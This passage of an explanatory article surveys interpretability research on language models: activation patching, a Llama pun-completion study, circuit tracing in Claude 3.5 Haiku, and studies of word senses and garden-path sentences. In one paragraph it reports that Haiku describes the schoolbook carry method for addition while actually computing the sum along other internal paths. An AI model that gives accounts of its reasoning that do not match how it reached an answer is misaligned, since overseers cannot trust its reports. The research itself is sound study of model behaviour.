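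### Reading out and changing

In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Bau reduced much of the study of neural networks to two questions: "what does it know, and what does it use?"

Researchers approach the first question by reading information out of the model's activations. A language model passes each word through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts that word's activations. Northeastern's *Week 1* describes a simple method called the logit lens, which turns the activations of a middle layer into a predicted next word, as if that layer were the last. After "Miles Davis plays the", the prediction changes across the layers from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn", then "trumpet".

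According to the notes, information can show up in a readout without affecting the answer. The labels that people or programs give to patterns in the activations can also mislead. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such patterns, lists one in GPT-2 with two labels, each written by a language model: "puns or wordplay in text" and instances of the word "pun". If the second label is right, the pattern should be active in an essay about puns but not during the boat joke.

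To find out what a network uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the answer. One common method is activation patching, which Northeastern's *Week 5* explains with capital cities:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but at one place in the network put in the stored activations from the France prompt.
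4. See how far the answer moves towards "Paris".

The effect of a patch is

effect = P(Paris | patch) − P(Paris | no patch)

where P is the probability that the model gives to "Paris". A large effect means that this place in the network carries information that decides between the two answers. By repeating the procedure for every layer and word, researchers can map where the information is.

The Othello researchers read the board out of the network and then edited it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a successful edit can show that a network represents a concept and that the concept affects its behavior, but that this falls far short of understanding the network step by step, as one would a computer program.

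### Finishing two hundred puns

Bau's Neural Mechanics course also produced *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?* (2026), a study of whether models have an internal representation of "pun awareness". The work so far is preliminary. Its dataset has 205 sentences that stop before the last word, such as "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with". A literal ending would be "theft", and the pun is "battery". Commercial language models wrote most of the sentences and rated them, and the researchers edited the final set by hand.

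Five of Meta's Llama models completed each sentence 21 times, and the table shows the percentage of completions that were puns. The first column covers all 205 sentences, each presented on its own. The other columns cover 50 sentences that models normally finish literally, each placed after two other jokes from the set. Those two jokes ended literally in one condition and with their puns in the other.

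| Llama model | 205 sentences alone | 50 sentences after literal endings | 50 sentences after puns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 billion | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| 70 billion (version 3.1) | 36 | 14 | 52 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| 405 billion | 41 | 22 | 64 |

The first column is hard to interpret. Even the smallest model gave the pun for 24 of the sentences, but a model could complete some of these from a fixed phrase alone. For example, an arctic navigator who is great at parties knows how to break the "ice". If the smallest model always got these 24 right, they would account for about 12 of its 16 points. Another 88 sentences almost never produced a pun. Every model completed "The tailor won his court case because he had an excellent" with "lawyer" instead of "suit", but "lawyer" is a sensible ending and the models had not been asked for a joke.

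The other two columns are more useful because the final sentence is the same in both. Two finished puns raised the share of pun endings by 2 points in the two small models and by 36 to 42 points in the large ones. The large models could evidently find many puns that they didn't produce by default. *Experiments*, a companion page, reports that the largest model's share of literal endings fell from 70% to 26%.

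Each model gave one answer to each of 50 sentences, so a difference of 2 percentage points is a single pun. Neural Mechanics describes the jump between 8 and 70 billion parameters as a "phase transition", but the study tested no models of intermediate size, so the change could be gradual. The experiment also has no neutral condition. The large models gave some puns even after literal endings, perhaps because a sentence about an arrested iPhone sounds like the start of a joke however it ends.

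This is still evidence about behavior. The earlier puns could tell a model that jokes are wanted, and it could then look for a word with links to both "tailor" and "court case". "Suit" has both, and finding it doesn't require a representation of a man in a courtroom. The study says as much by listing the internal tests that should come next:

- find the layer at which a model begins to represent the double meaning;
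- look for a feature or direction in the activations that separates a "pun mode" from a "straight mode";
- switch that feature off and see whether the model can still make puns;
- check whether switching it off also damages other abilities, such as handling words with several meanings.

In Northeastern's *Week 4* course notes, students look for a "pun direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on ordinary sentences from its average on puns. That direction could easily reflect the style of jokes, which is what RoBERTa seems to have learned from the old pun collection. Another page of Northeastern notes recommends including "almost-puns", much like the altered puns in PunBreak, which would help with this problem.

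A model could have a "pun mode", a reliable internal signal that a joke is coming, without holding both meanings of a pun at once. Switching that signal off could stop the puns even if the model never represented "suit" as clothing and as a legal case at the same time.

### Dallas, Texas and a rabbit

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a commercial model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. In outline, it works like this:

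1. Train a second network to imitate part of the model. The imitation consists of up to 30 million units called features, of which only a few are active at any time. Many respond to something that a person can name, such as Texas.
2. Run the imitation on one prompt. Add back whatever it gets wrong, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words that each word draws on.
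3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Drop the weak contributions, which leaves a graph of the main steps.
4. Look at the texts that activate each feature most, label it, and group features with similar labels.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

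Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

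They then replaced the Texas features with features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the answer must have depended on the intermediate step of identifying the state.

The step from Dallas to Texas is like the one a listener needs to get from the ham sandwich to the customer. But Dallas is in Texas whatever the text says, so the step shows only that Haiku uses general knowledge, whereas a model has to get the link between the sandwich and the customer from the story. The graph also includes a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. Both routes contributed to the answer, so the model doesn't use just one of them.

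The other result, which is closer to wordplay, concerns verse. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. This suggests that it represented possible rhymes before starting the line, rather than searching for one near the end.

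The researchers tested whether these features mattered by changing them. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It usually built a sensible line around the new word. For example, a poem about moonlight ended on the meadow's "verdant green". One exception was a verse about a bot named Claude, which ended with the bot trying to be "helpful and green". The same edits had no effect when made at any other point in the line.

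Haiku can choose a word that fits both a sound and a subject, and then write a line that leads to it, much as a punster does. The result is also evidence that tokenization doesn't hide all sounds from a model. But "rabbit" has only one meaning in the couplet, so the experiment doesn't show whether Haiku could plan a word that carries two meanings at once.

In a third case, a model's explanation did not match how it reached its answer. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones and carry the 1. The model had learned to do sums and to explain them separately. If the same is true of jokes, a good explanation of a pun could come from a different process from the one that recognised it.

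The researchers describe serious limits to the method. It gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. They found planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the method missed the features. In a separate test on a small 18-layer model, the best imitation predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. Adding back the errors makes the imitation's output match the original's for a given prompt, but the imitation may still produce it in a different way, which is why step 5 matters.

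For stories and jokes, the method's biggest gap is probably in attention. It copies the model's attention patterns, so it can follow information from one word to another but can't explain why the model moved it. According to the Northeastern notes, general facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, seem to depend mostly on other parts of the network, while attention heads keep track of links that hold only in the current text. A situation model needs such links, as in the notes' example of a tall person and a short person who walk into a room, after which the tall one sits down.

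### One word, two meanings

Studies of ambiguous words cover a small part of what a pun requires. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examined how the Pythia models distinguish the animal in "She liked the friendly lamb" from the meat in "She liked the marinated lamb". These models are available in several sizes and from different stages of training.

The researchers measured how well the distance between a word's activations in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. Distances in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, and those in a model with 410 million explained 52%. Distances in the best model explained 60%, not far from the 64% the researchers give as human level.

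In the smallest model, two attention heads began to link "lamb" to the word before it at about the stage in training when the model got better at telling the senses apart. Removing such heads made both models worse at this, especially the smallest, so the link between a word and its cue helps with the task. But the heads in the smallest model worked less well when the researchers moved the cue, for example by writing "tense kind of atmosphere" instead of "tense atmosphere". They may have learned partly to attend to whatever word comes just before. Several heads in the larger model were less affected by these changes.

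In August 2026 Scott, Pat and Liesaputra published *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, which follows the two senses of a word through every layer of three models. They measured how far apart the activations h₁ and h₂ for the two uses are with the cosine distance,

distance = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

which is 0 if they point in the same direction. They also patched activations from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next words then matched those of the sentence the patch came from. The table gives both results for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank".

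| | Distance: early layers | Middle | Late | Words matched (%): early layers | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 34 | 79 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 28 | 73 | 95 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 23 | 66 | 95 |

The two uses are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move closer again, although the predictions for the next word keep diverging. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still encode the difference between the senses in a form that the distance doesn't capture, and that this difference drives the output.

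The patching shows that the late activations determine the output, but this follows largely from how the models work. At the final layer, a language model calculates its next word from the activations of the latest word alone, so replacing those activations near the end will replace the prediction, however the two sentences differ. Patching the middle layers provides better evidence, because the later layers could still have restored the original meaning from the rest of the sentence and mostly didn't.

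A more basic problem is that these models read from left to right, so the activations at a word reflect only that word and the words before it. That is why Rivière and Trott used only sentences in which the cue comes first. One of Scott and colleagues' example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", which are identical up to "bank", so a swap at "bank" can't change anything. In other pairs the openings differ, but the cue still comes too late, as in "The bank of the river was muddy". Some of the distance in the table may therefore come from the different openings rather than the different senses. The distances were much smaller in a control with reordered sentences about a cat and a mouse, but those sentences used the same words throughout.

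Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, seem to contradict the finding that the senses come back together. In three small models and 15 pairs of sentences, they found the two uses of a word up to 5.6 times as far apart by the last layer. But they averaged the activations over all the words in each sentence, so their figure also reflects differences in the surrounding words.

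All three studies are about choosing between meanings. When a model reads about marinated lamb, it should discard the animal sense of the word. To understand a pun, it has to keep a meaning that the rest of the sentence would normally rule out, and experiments on "lamb" or "bank" can't show whether it does.

### Dad jokes and garden paths

A garden-path sentence misleads the reader about its grammar. In "The old man the boat", most people first take "the old man" to be a person, then have to reread when they find that "man" is the verb and the sentence means that old people crew the boat. Jokes often require a similar rereading. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (October 2026), Storer and Zimmerman looked for signs of this rereading in RoBERTa's activations.

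They gave RoBERTa each sentence one word at a time and recorded how far, and in what direction, the activations of a chosen token moved after each addition. For a token whose activations are tₙ after n words, each step is

D(tₙ) = tₙ − tₙ₋₁

For garden-path sentences, the steps formed a path with a sharp bend near the misleading words, which the researchers call a "U-turn". The path differed most from that of a clearer version of the same sentence at the bend, and then the two converged. A small program that received only the paths could tell garden-path sentences from the clearer versions 98.5% of the time, and did as well on a second collection. Shuffling the steps reduced accuracy to about 56%, so their order mattered.

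The researchers then averaged the paths for several hundred "dad jokes" from Reddit and found a similar U shape across the whole joke. This suggests that jokes and misleading sentences have something in common inside a network, but the evidence is only a similarity between average curves. The garden-path sentences had matched controls and the jokes had none, so any short text with a set-up and a reply might produce a similar curve. The final punctuation mark could also bend the curve, since the researchers suspected that it caused a large jump in another part of the study. They treat the joke result as exploratory and suggest comparing jokes with monologues.

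They also did not change the path to see what would happen. RoBERTa's path may be U-shaped because the model revises its reading of a joke, or because new words keep arriving that don't fit the old ones. Only an intervention could show whether anything later in the network depends on the U shape.

### The experiment nobody has published

None of these studies edits a large model's representation of a pun's second meaning, or of a scene, and measures the effect on the answer. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

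The closest evidence that models represent scenes may be a 2023 study of Winograd sentences, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes. By intervening inside language models, the researchers found distinct circuits that combine information from the context to resolve a pronoun. The survey takes this as a hint that models may build implicit "situation models". It is a hint at most, because a circuit can combine context without a situation model. A circuit that uses the word "big" to choose the trophy must combine context, but the GPT-2 circuit that chooses "John" does too, and it works by looking for a repeated name.

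The materials for testing puns already exist. The tailor sentence is the same after two puns as after two literal endings, so researchers could locate the pun mode by patching activations from one run into the other and checking whether the ending changes from "lawyer" to "suit". To test whether a model uses both meanings, they could remove only the representation of "sale" from the boat joke, leaving "sail" intact. A model that relied on both should stop classifying the sentence as a pun but still correctly say what the boat is for. Removing an unrelated meaning should change neither answer.

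Researchers could use the version of the omelet story in which both husband and wife sing to test whether the model represents the scene. They would leave the text unchanged, edit whatever in the model links the husband to the omelet so that it links his wife to it instead, and then ask the model several questions. If the model answers from one representation of the scene, the edit should change its answers about who wants the beer and who is eating the soup, but not its answer that both are singing. If only the answer about the beer changed, the edit probably affected only the choice of a name.
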